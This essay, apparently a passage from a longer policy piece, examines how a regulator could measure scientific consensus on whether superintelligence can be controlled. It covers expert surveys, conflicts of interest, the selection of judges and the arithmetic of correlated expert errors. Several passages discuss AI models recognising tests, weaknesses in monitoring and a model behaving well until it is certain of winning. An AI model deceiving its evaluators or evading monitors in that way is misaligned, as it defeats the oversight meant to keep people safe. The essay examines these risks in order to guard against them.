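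The most quoted survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16%. They asked a second random group for the probability that this will happen because humans cannot control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, and the wording of the question probably explains much of the difference.

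Other organisations have since put similar questions to other people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a standing panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first results, from 339 experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. For its earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants were specialists in the subject, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* collected answers in February 2026 from 59 people attending a summit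 on existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience at an event at Harvard.

| Who answered | Outcome in the question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's group of 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
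| Conference authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| Worried specialists in the group of 22 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 40–60% |

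The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 400, partly because the questions differed. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that insiders who quote a p(doom) mean different things by "doom", and some mean literal extinction. But the conference authors, the safety leaders and the Harvard audience answered very similarly worded questions, and their medians still range from 5% to about 50%.

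The high figures come mostly from people who chose to spend time on AI risk. One commenter on the summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, told them to read memos by central figures in the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even if they did, the choice of whom to invite could still have biased the results.

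A person's profession seems to matter much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Field asked people to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. The safety researchers' average is weak evidence, because all nine of that group's averages are multiples of one-seventh and so probably come from seven people, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. On these figures, a regulator could add economists or leave out industry engineers without changing such results much, but giving alignment researchers extra weight would change them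 a lot.

It is hard to tell whether alignment researchers worry because of what they have learned or took up the subject because they were already worried. Field leans towards the first explanation and suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the "overstated" statement was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. When Field had participants read about AI risk for five minutes, their opinions hardly changed, though such a short reading is a weak test.

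Pollsters have known for over a decade that it matters which experts they ask. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups, including a conference on the philosophy of AI, the Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They warned that these groups had different "theoretical-ideological backgrounds", and that the philosophers at the conference were often critical of claims that progress would be easy.

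Tegmark said in the debate with Ball that "most scientists who work on this" agree that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. He is probably right whichever scientists are counted, since hardly anyone claims to have solved the problem. The choice of scientists will matter once a developer claims to have a solution.

### Asking what worries people instead

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because doing so treats them as having a privileged view of the future. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a similar complaint. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he had declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective.

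In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team analysed 4,260 responses. Existential risk was named by 3%, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control. Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was about the same in universities and in industry.

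This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3% is useful evidence about researchers' priorities, but the consensus condition requires an estimate of danger. None of these surveys provides quite the right estimate, because they asked about AI in general and the condition is about whether a particular project is safe.

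Low response rates weaken all of these surveys. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The response rate was 15%, so those people made up about 6% of everyone contacted. The 85% who did not reply could have answered either way, so the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who reply can differ from those who don't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that respondents to a 2019 survey had less-cited work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. Such surveys therefore tend to miss prominent researchers and people in companies. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3% of those contacted finished it.

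A regulator could get a much better estimate from a smaller survey. If the regulator paid 400 randomly chosen experts to answer and 90% did, a result of 38% would put the true share between 34% and 44%, depending on how the rest would have answered, plus or minus about five points for sampling error.

Some people may also suggest asking AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their answers are not much use as a second opinion, because the models learned from human writing, quite possibly including reports of the same surveys, and most of their developers have money at stake.

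### Signatures are not a sample

Some writers treat lists of signatures as evidence of consensus. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal with a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assert a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. Their evidence includes the hundreds of well-known people who signed the 2023 extinction statement and the 38% in the AI Impacts survey. But 38% is a minority, and the 58% who gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance would have been better evidence, if 5% counts as significant.

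An open letter doesn't record who declined to sign. If 2,000 of the Statement's signatories were AI researchers, they would be about 1% of the authors whom O'Donovan and colleagues counted. That share would be equally consistent with 1% of the field agreeing and with almost everyone agreeing but very few having got round to signing.

An organiser with a large enough pool of graduates to draw on can collect a long list of signatures for almost any position. The Global Warming Petition Project collected more than 31,000 from Americans with science degrees who denied that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. The 2023 letter calling for an AI pause has only slightly more. Yet surveys of publishing climate scientists found overwhelming agreement that people are heating the planet.

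A list proves that the people named on it hold a view, so the Statement's signatures from Hinton, Bengio and Russell are enough to refute the claim that no serious scientist supports a prohibition.

### Money on the line

In the debate that Shapira transcribes, Tegmark wants the judges to be independent experts "who don't have money on the line", which he says excludes anyone who works for the AI companies. He says regulators do this "in all other areas".

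Tegmark's rule is stricter than existing practice, because regulators do not entirely exclude experts with conflicts of interest. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees certify much of the work on Boeing's own planes, because the agency has too few engineers who know the designs. The Food and Drug Administration may allow an adviser with a financial conflict onto a committee if it needs that person's expertise badly enough. These exceptions exist for good reasons, but they can go terribly wrong. When the aviation agency approved the 737 MAX, its staff did not fully understand flight-control software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. That failure is a fair argument for a stricter rule.

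With AI, though, the rule excludes most people with direct knowledge of the strongest models. Companies keep those models private for months before release and publish little about how they train them. Judges with no connection to a company would know its system mainly from the company's own documents. The problem is also growing. More than 75% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the team warns that researchers' views will become harder to hear as companies take over the field.

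The best solution is to separate giving evidence from judging it. Company staff would testify, with legal protection if they contradict their employer, and people with no stake in the outcome would decide. The judges would also need to test the model themselves. This is possible, since the evaluator METR has studied Anthropic from the inside, but METR needed the company's consent. A regulator could make such access a condition of applying.

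Former employees of AI companies have useful knowledge, but they may also have money at stake. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. Others in his position may well have signed and kept quiet. OpenAI later said it would not take back anyone's shares.

The rule against judges with a financial stake also needs limits. It has to cover competitors, because an Anthropic engineer would gain if the regulator rejected OpenAI's application. But anyone with a pension invested in American shares has a small stake in AI, and excluding all of them would leave almost no one to judge. It would be reasonable to exclude people who are paid by the applicant or a direct rival, or who own more than a modest amount of shares in either.

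If company staff can't judge, paid campaigners shouldn't either. Their organisations raise money by opposing superintelligence and would lose much of their purpose if scientists declared it safe. Campaigners can still testify, as the companies can. By this standard Tegmark could testify but not judge, since he chairs the institute that organised the Statement.

Safety researchers who live on grants are a harder case. Much of their money comes from donors who fear AI and would have less reason to give if they stopped fearing it. But a grant is usually just a salary, and a researcher who lost it could probably find better-paid work at an AI company. One respondent to the survey of safety leaders complained that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". That gives young researchers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Requiring grant-funded researchers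 to disclose their funding is more practical than excluding them, because a rule that excluded everyone with a grant or a company salary would leave hardly anybody who works full-time on controlling AI.

People who signed the Statement should be eligible to count as experts, because expressing an opinion is different from having a stake. A judge who owns shares in a company must withdraw from its case, but one who has written about company law does not have to. The Statement also leaves room for signatories to change their minds, since it names the conditions under which the prohibition should end. Disqualifying them would discourage scientists from sharing their views.

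Some people on either side might still give the same answer whatever the safety case contained. Before any application arrives, a regulator could ask every candidate to write down what evidence would change their mind. Having no answer wouldn't prove that a candidate was biased, because a physicist would have no answer about a perpetual-motion machine either. But the regulator ought to know how many candidates had none, since enough of them could make the condition impossible to meet, or meaningless.

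### Choosing experts without a track record

Philosophers have studied the more general problem of how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Alvin Goldman's article "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and the judgement of qualified peers, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past record. Goldman thought the past record might be the best evidence of the five. A layperson who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still check whether it happens on the predicted day.

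Nobody can yet check predictions about superintelligence against outcomes, and if a prediction of safety were wrong, there might be nobody left to learn from it. Credentials don't settle who counts as an expert either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the Statement, while LeCun, as Field notes, puts the risk at effectively zero. The award is good evidence that all three know how to build neural networks, but that skill is weak evidence of knowing whether anyone can control a superintelligent one.

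Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't follow the arguments can at least notice which side has answers to the other's objections. This is of limited help, since the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks examining each other's reasons and neither side moved much towards the other. Goldman also warns that agreement among experts means little if they all copied the same source, which is a problem for anyone measuring the consensus.

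Researchers have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents gave even odds that within 27 years AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude found a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. LEAP experts were also cautious in 2025, when their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The panel did better over a shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed a new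 model had already reached 3.1 hours.

This record should lower our confidence in conference authors as forecasters and raise it in people who expected fast progress. But those people include campaigners who expect a catastrophe and company leaders who expect to manage the risk, so we can't use their record on speed to judge which of them is right about danger. Control research could provide a more relevant record. Before each new model appeared, researchers could predict which safety methods would fail on it, and a regulator could score the predictions. A few years of scores would show who understands the failures of existing systems, though not whether that understanding extends to much stronger ones.

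The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a test of expertise that does not require a track record. *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) treats experience as a better guide than credentials or past success, particularly for new problems. It distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it fluently with those who do. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in one experiment he and a physicist answered the same technical questions. Nine specialists compared the answers. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two took Collins for the physicist.

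No one has contributory expertise in controlling a superintelligence. Many people have it in testing, attacking and restraining today's models, which is the closest available experience. Aviation engineers and security specialists could also count as experts under the idea of interactional expertise, because some months of close contact with the field could teach them enough about AI to apply what they know about accidents or theft.

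O'Donovan and colleagues add a reason to prefer people with hands-on experience. They cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", the idea that people who work directly on a technology are less sure about it than people one step away, such as its managers. They think their survey supports this, but it had no separate group of managers for comparison. They report the share of "don't know" answers for only one question, where it was 5% among researchers and 25% among the British public.

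For OpenAI's application, all this points towards several lists of experts instead of one:

- People who have spent at least two of the past five years testing or attacking AI models would assess the shutdown drills and break-out attempts.
- Security specialists would assess theft and misuse.
- Accident investigators and scholars of corporate behaviour would assess whether the company would keep to its plans.

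Researchers who have published on machine learning would qualify only if they had the relevant experience. National academies could draw up the lists of experts, since they already check their committee members for conflicts of interest.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The first is that someone has to combine the separate judgements into one probability, and no profession is clearly good at doing that for an unprecedented event. The second is that people with experience of controlling AI often chose the work because they were worried. The regulator should therefore publish each list's results separately, so that everyone could see whether the alignment researchers were the only ones unconvinced and debate whether that was because they knew more. The academies would have to finish the lists before OpenAI applied, because anyone choosing judges afterwards could guess how they would vote.

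## Measuring agreement and judging what it proves

Once the claim is written and the lists of experts are final, the next step is to find out how many of those experts accept it. Researchers have measured scientific agreement by counting papers, surveying scientists, and having a committee write down what all its members can accept. They have mostly used these methods on subjects with decades of accumulated evidence, which superintelligence lacks.

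### Counting papers

*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) examined 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers sorted the abstracts by what they implied about the cause of warming. Of the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed the view that people are warming the planet, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. The famous figure of 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position.

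Leaving out two-thirds of the sample is defensible because scientists rarely restate what their field takes for granted. A paper on Jupiter's moons, for example, doesn't affirm that the Earth goes round the sun. The team also invited authors to rate their own papers, though only about one in seven replied. In these ratings, the share of papers with no position fell to 35.5%, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed the consensus.

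The economist Richard Tol argued in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* that the sample was unrepresentative, included many irrelevant papers and rested on poor data. *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016) adds that the team never described how it kept the raters independent of one another. Anyone designing a new count should take these complaints seriously, but they do little to weaken the conclusion, because an earlier survey of Earth scientists and an earlier analysis of public statements also found about 97% agreement among active climate researchers. Tol himself has said he has little reason to doubt that the consensus is correct.

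For superintelligence, a count of papers today would produce almost nothing usable. Most AI papers would fall under "no position", and here that silence would not mean their authors took safety for granted. Papers that do discuss control mostly exist because their authors think it is an unsolved problem, so the count would lean towards danger for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A literature also takes time to build up. Climate scientists had 20 years of papers to count, but a safety case filed in June 2027 would have none. And AI can now write papers cheaply, so a company could probably get a few hundred favourable ones if it needed them.

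### Surveying scientists

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, wants a permanent system for asking the world's scientists what they think. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 trial in which a coordinator recruited at each institution invited the scientists there by email to take a "10 second survey". Respondents chose one of five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, to the statement that science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. According to Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024), 6,807 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries took part. They were 33.9% of those invited, which the university calls a record for a large global survey of scientists. The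 network later grew to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, but Linköping University (2025) reported that the organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

Coda Story recounts an earlier trial in which Vickers asked colleagues whether grass is green, expecting them all to agree. They argued instead about whether colour belongs to grass or to light, and the answers were nearly worthless. A survey that uses the word "controllably" would need very careful wording to avoid the same problem.

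Grove's *'Institute for scientific facts' aims to smash fake news* quotes Vickers as saying that nobody really knows when to call something a fact, but that 95% agreement would let you make a judgement. Vickers used the same figure in his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). This is one philosopher's proposal, and The Journalist's Resource, an advice site for reporters, warns against assuming that consensus requires any particular percentage. The Statement's word, "broad", sounds weaker than 95%.

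A threshold that high is also hard to verify. Even with the 90% response rate in the paid survey of 400 experts proposed earlier, if 95% of respondents agreed, the share of all 400 who agree could be anywhere between 85.5% and 95.5%. To use a 95% threshold, a regulator would need answers from nearly everyone on its lists. It would also have to decide beforehand whether "agree" counts the same as "strongly agree".

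Scientists surveyed today would clearly answer no. No developer has filed a safety case for a superintelligence, so there is nothing to accept, and hardly any scientists claim to know how to control one. The ten-second format can establish that, but it would be a poor way to judge a real application, because nobody can assess several hundred pages of engineering in ten seconds.

### Negotiated assessments

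The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel, assesses scientific agreement without taking a count. Its authors read the literature and write a report, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 review comments.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses standard terms to describe how certain its findings are. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels. Where they can give a probability, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. The panel judged it likely in 2001 that people had caused most of the recent warming, very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013. In 2021 it called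 human influence on the warming unequivocal. These percentages express how sure the authors are that a claim is true. They are easy to confuse with the percentage of scientists who believe it, so a law requiring "95% consensus" would have to specify which percentage it referred to.

Negotiation is slow and can obscure bad news. Delegates in Madrid in 1995 argued at length over a single adjective before settling on a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2007 the panel projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any rapid acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because the panel found too little published work to quantify it. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues complained that year in "The Limits of Consensus" that the pursuit of agreement had obscured the worst possibilities. The same failure would be serious in an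 assessment of superintelligence, because its main purpose would be to judge those possibilities.

AI already has two bodies of this kind. One is the group of about 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, that writes the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate advisers to it but don't approve the text. The report's first full edition, in January 2025, recorded that experts disagreed widely about loss of control over the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. In the IPCC's terms, that is low agreement on limited evidence. The other body is a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its remit excludes military uses, so it could not easily assess whether a hostile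 state might steal a system and use it as a weapon.

Either body could confidently say today that scientists have not agreed that superintelligence will be safe. But neither was designed to rule on one company's application, and an annual report would come too late for a developer who wants an answer in months.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose one of these methods finds that 95% of the experts accept the claim about OpenAI's system. Experts can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with whether a claim is true. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is good evidence when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it.

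Miller gives some troubling cases of agreement. Soviet biologists agreed on Trofim Lysenko's theory of how organisms adapt, but those who disagreed risked the Gulag. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

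A scientific consensus can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. For about thirty years, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist apparently refuted the rival theory, that bacteria caused them, in 1954. Physiologists thought that no bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies had little interest in a one-off cure. These largely independent factors all helped sustain the same mistake. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to show that they could cause disease, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2005.

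Miller proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees. The first, social calibration, requires that people who agree use the same standards of evidence and broadly the same concepts. The draft claim defines "safely" and "controllably" but not what counts as evidence. One expert might regard 30,000 trials without a break-out as strong support, while another might dismiss them all because a capable model can detect when it is being watched. This is a real concern, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If both experts vote yes, they agree on the claim but not on what counts as evidence for it.

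Miller's next condition is apparent consilience, meaning that several different kinds of evidence seem to point the same way and nobody is suppressing evidence that doesn't. For an AI system, the evidence might include attempted break-outs, inspection of the model's inner workings and the record of its predecessors. The judges have to be able to see this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that when METR, an evaluator, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which may be a good reason, but other scientists then have to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

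The last condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking is harmless, supported by several kinds of study, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded them all. The studies might still be right, but the funding would explain the agreement at least as well as the facts would. Safety research on the strongest AI models is in a similar position, because outsiders can usually test them only with the maker's permission. A consensus would be much stronger evidence if it included people from different countries, with different employers and funders.

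Miller also treats a consensus as something a group jointly accepts, meaning that members let a claim stand as the group's position even if some privately doubt it. On that view, a signed report comes closer to a consensus than a poll does. But the geneticists of 1956 had a signed report too. A regulator could easily guard against a repeat by asking the same experts both to sign a joint assessment and to answer an anonymous survey. A large gap between the two, such as 98% signing but only 80% accepting the claim in private, would be a warning sign.

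### A thousand experts who count as five

We can roughly estimate how much shared mistakes reduce the value of agreement. Suppose that n experts each estimate a risk, that their errors are typically the same size, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0.2, a fifth of the variance in each expert's error comes from something they all share, such as a flawed test or an assumption everyone learned as a student.

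If each error has variance σ², the average of the n estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 experts and r = 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about five.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
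|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many people a regulator asks, so recruiting another 900 machine-learning authors would add very little. The regulator would gain much more by recruiting people who make different mistakes. Suppose ten alignment researchers, ten accident investigators and ten security specialists estimated the chance that OpenAI's staff would fail to halt the system in a real emergency. If errors correlated at 0.2 within each profession and not at all between professions, those 30 people would count as nearly eleven independent people, more than twice as many as 1,000 people from one profession. In practice the professions would share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

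Nobody knows r for superintelligence, since calculating it requires knowing the right answers. It is unlikely to be near zero, because the AI researchers and forecasters who expected machines to take decades to solve famous mathematical problems nearly all erred in the same direction. A regulator that scored experts' predictions about ordinary models, as suggested earlier, could estimate r from those scores, which would be better than assuming independence.

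Discussion makes the calculation harder. Miller points out that critical debate and a division of labour can leave a group better informed than its members would be alone, even though their opinions then depend on one another. But discussion also spreads mistakes. If it halved the variance of each expert's error and doubled the correlation between them, the average of a large group would be no more accurate than before. A sensible regulator would collect private estimates first, let the experts argue, and then collect estimates again. The regulator could then at least see whether everyone had moved towards the most famous expert's estimate.

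### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

The closest thing to a real trial of this took place in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* that August argued, among other things, that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their makers did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, notes that the company had previously rated this risk "very low". Anthropic based its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern how well the company's safeguards would limit the harm.

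Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

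A survey with one question would count these reviewers as agreeing with Anthropic. But their main reason for agreeing becomes weaker as models improve, and it will no longer apply by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. A consensus based on that reason would not be evidence for or against ending the prohibition.

There was a similar case earlier, in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report, on the risk of AI automating research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

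Experts can agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose a safety case offers three barriers, any one of which would prevent disaster: the model is too weak to escape, it wouldn't try to, and monitors would catch it if it did. A third of the experts trust only the first barrier, a third only the second and a third only the third. Every expert votes that the system is safe, although two-thirds of them reject each reason for thinking so. If a regulator gave each barrier a one-in-three chance of working, to match its support, and the barriers failed independently, all three would fail with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%, an unacceptably high risk.

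The regulator should have experts vote on each main claim in the safety case as well as on the conclusion, and ask them which claims their vote on the conclusion depends on. If their agreement depends on the model being weak, it should lapse when the developer trains a stronger one.

### A small minority with a large number

Even experts who share their reasoning can leave the regulator with a difficult sum. Suppose 95% of them put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 5% put it at 50%. Almost anyone would call that a broad consensus. The average estimate is

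0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6%, which is 26 times the majority's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the minority.

The numbers are plausible, given how far apart sceptics and worried specialists were in the surveys described earlier. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a high estimate from inside a leading company, so such estimates don't come only from campaigners.

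Whether the average is the right number to use depends on why the estimates differ. If one group has understood the problem and the other hasn't, and the regulator can't tell which, it makes sense to weight each group's estimate by its chance of being right. The average does this when headcount is the only guide to that chance. If instead everyone sees a slightly different part of the same evidence, many statisticians would average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 0.14% here. The median is 0.1%. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of up to 26, so the regulator must make it before the estimates come in.

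For superintelligence, I think the plain average is the safer starting point, because the two camps seem to disagree more about how the world works than about details. If the regulator examines the minority's argument and finds it bad, it can give that argument less weight and arrive at a figure below 2.6%. But to bring the average down to 0.2%, the regulator would need to be 99.8% sure that the minority was wrong.

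A yes-or-no vote hides how much experts' risk estimates differ. Under the draft claim, an expert who puts the risk at one in 5,000 and another who puts it at one in two both answer no. The regulator should also ask each expert to estimate the risk.

### Can a few people block everything?

Taking small minorities seriously gives them power. If the regulator relies on the average answer, one expert in 1,000 who answers 100% raises it by a tenth of a percentage point, which is ten times the limit of one in 10,000. If the regulator requires a 95% vote, 21 experts out of 400 can keep the prohibition in place indefinitely. Some of them may be right, and others may oppose superintelligence on moral grounds and use the process to block it.

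Requiring unanimity would be unworkable. Miller considers a group of 100 people who are each 95% likely to believe some claim. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 believe it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Miller also notes that a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and no sensible person concludes that the question is open. If a handful of people can always prevent the condition from being met, the ban is effectively permanent, which is not what the Statement's text calls for.

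Lowering the threshold to 90% or 80% would make obstruction harder, but it would also make it easier to ignore a dissenter who is right, as Barry Marshall was. It would be better to require anyone who rejects the safety case to name the claim they think is false and, if possible, a test that would show it. The regulator would then give them access to the system and money to run the test. If they broke containment, the regulator would reject the application even if the other 399 experts had voted for it. If they tried hard and failed, the regulator could reasonably give their objection less weight.

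Testing can't settle some objections. An expert might argue that a superintelligent system would behave perfectly until it was certain of winning, so passing a test would be no evidence of safety. This is a serious argument, and its supporters can't be expected to propose an experiment that would be uninformative if they are right. Somebody has to judge the argument on its merits, which means the decision no longer rests on counting scientists, and whoever runs the count has more power than the Statement's wording suggests.

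### Pressure on the people being counted

Cook and colleagues counted papers whose authors didn't know they would be counted. Experts on superintelligence would know that their answers could decide whether the prohibition was lifted. Suppose 400 experts are to vote, the threshold is 95%, and 368 of them, or 92%, honestly accept the safety case. The developer needs 12 more votes. Twelve people are few enough for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake to win over with research grants, consulting contracts or the prospect of a job next year. Opponents could also change the result. If 384 experts honestly accept the case, opponents need to turn only five of them to block it, and some scientists would give in to public abuse or the loss of a donor.

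Outright bribery is probably a smaller danger than an evaluator's need for a company's cooperation, which gives it a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The harshness of the review supports their account, but readers can check this only because METR was allowed to publish. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR's published criticisms show that such an evaluator can disagree with the company it reviews, but not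 how it would behave if its verdict decided whether the company could go on operating.

A regulator can reduce these pressures. It could draw the voters at random from a much longer list a few weeks before the decision, so that nobody knew earlier whom to lobby. It could pay them out of a levy on all developers and bar them from working for the applicant for some years afterwards. A secret ballot would protect them from angry employers and crowds. The regulator needs to examine the voters' reasons, which secrecy makes harder, but it could publish those reasons without names.

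It would also help if a regulator began asking scientists about control methods now, while no decision depends on the answers, so that it had a baseline. Vickers and colleagues designed their network to survey scientists repeatedly and track changes of opinion. If agreement jumped from 60% to 96% in the months after a company applied, with no new experiment to explain it, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the vote.

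## Deciding what public assent is for

The consensus condition has an obvious purpose, which is to prevent a disaster. The Statement gives no purpose for "strong public buy-in", and at least four are plausible:

- Permission: superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to run the risk, so developers need their agreement first.
- Error-checking: if many people have to agree, a few overconfident developers can't act on a mistake.
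- Choice: people may not want superintelligence even if it is safe, and the decision belongs to them.
- Coalition: the clause lets people with very different worries sign the same sentence.

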